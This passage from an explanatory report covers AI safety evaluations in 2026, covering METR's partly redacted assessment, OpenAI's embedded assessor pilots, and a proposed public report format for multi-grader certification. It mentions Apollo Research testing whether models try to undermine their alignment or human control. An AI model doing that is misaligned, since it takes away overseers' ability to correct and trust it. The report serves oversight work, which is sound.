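Readers can't fully check the disagreement, though. In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR had the right to reveal that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

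In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

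The assessors have different jobs. Apollo Research will have six people spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

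NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same criticism in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he welcomes the choice of assessors. Restricted access matters when combining results because an evaluator who reports no danger may not have been able to look for it.

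Neither company appears to have published a rule for turning evaluators' conflicting findings into one verdict. OpenAI's protocols include a section on oversight and dispute resolution, which may cover some conflicts. A k-sum would be hard to apply to these findings because the assessors examine different questions and METR states its main conclusions in words rather than as scores on a common scale.

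### What an adequate report contains

A certifier who uses a worst-score rule should publish enough for someone else to recalculate the result and challenge it.

| Part of the report | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Individual scores | Each grader's score before and after calibration, and how the certifier handled missing scores |
| Panel membership and lineage | Who runs and pays for each grader, its base model and version, its prompt and tools, and what it shares with other graders or the model under assessment |
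| Rule | The definition of harm, the risk limit, k, the order of averaging, and the date on which the certifier fixed them |
| Other values of k | The result and verdict for every k from 1 to n |
| Audit sample | How the certifier drew it, how many cases experts reviewed, the misses and false alarms they found, and the range for the true risk |
| Unresolved dissents | What the grader found, who tried to reproduce it, and what remains open |
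| Limits | Dangers that nobody tested for, redactions, and an expiry date |

For the first nine-grader panel, the row on other values of k would show readers that the verdict depends on how much weight they give to two harsh graders. For the closely agreeing panel, only the audit row would show the problem.

Lineage will often be incomplete because developers don't disclose everything about their models. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the rule that "unknown is not independent", so a certifier shouldn't count two graders as separate just because nobody has shown a connection. They also want each important record to show whether the observation finished, which cases it came from, and what the auditor excluded and why. They cite a survey of 3,413 public web addresses in which 74 readings stopped at exactly the software's size limit, so those records could be authentic and still cover only the first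 part of each file.

Publishing raw scores also helps people catch ordinary software faults. A mismatch between two parts of Gilda and Gilda's testing system had recorded every script failure as a success. They didn't catch it by running tests or inspecting the output, and found it only when they examined the database.

Some material, such as working instructions for an attack, can't be made public. The certifier can give a regulator the full report and state in the public version what is missing and whether the verdict depends on it, as METR did. Graders withheld from the developer can stay anonymous while they are in use, provided the report gives their number and type.

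The expiry date matters because tests become outdated as models change and test questions leak into training data. Gilda and Gilda propose treating expired evidence as uncertain, not as disproved. An expired pass would then become a withheld verdict, and the developer would need a new assessment to renew the pass.

If the certifier passes a model while a grader still objects, the report should include that grader's own account of the danger and the certifier's reason for accepting the risk.
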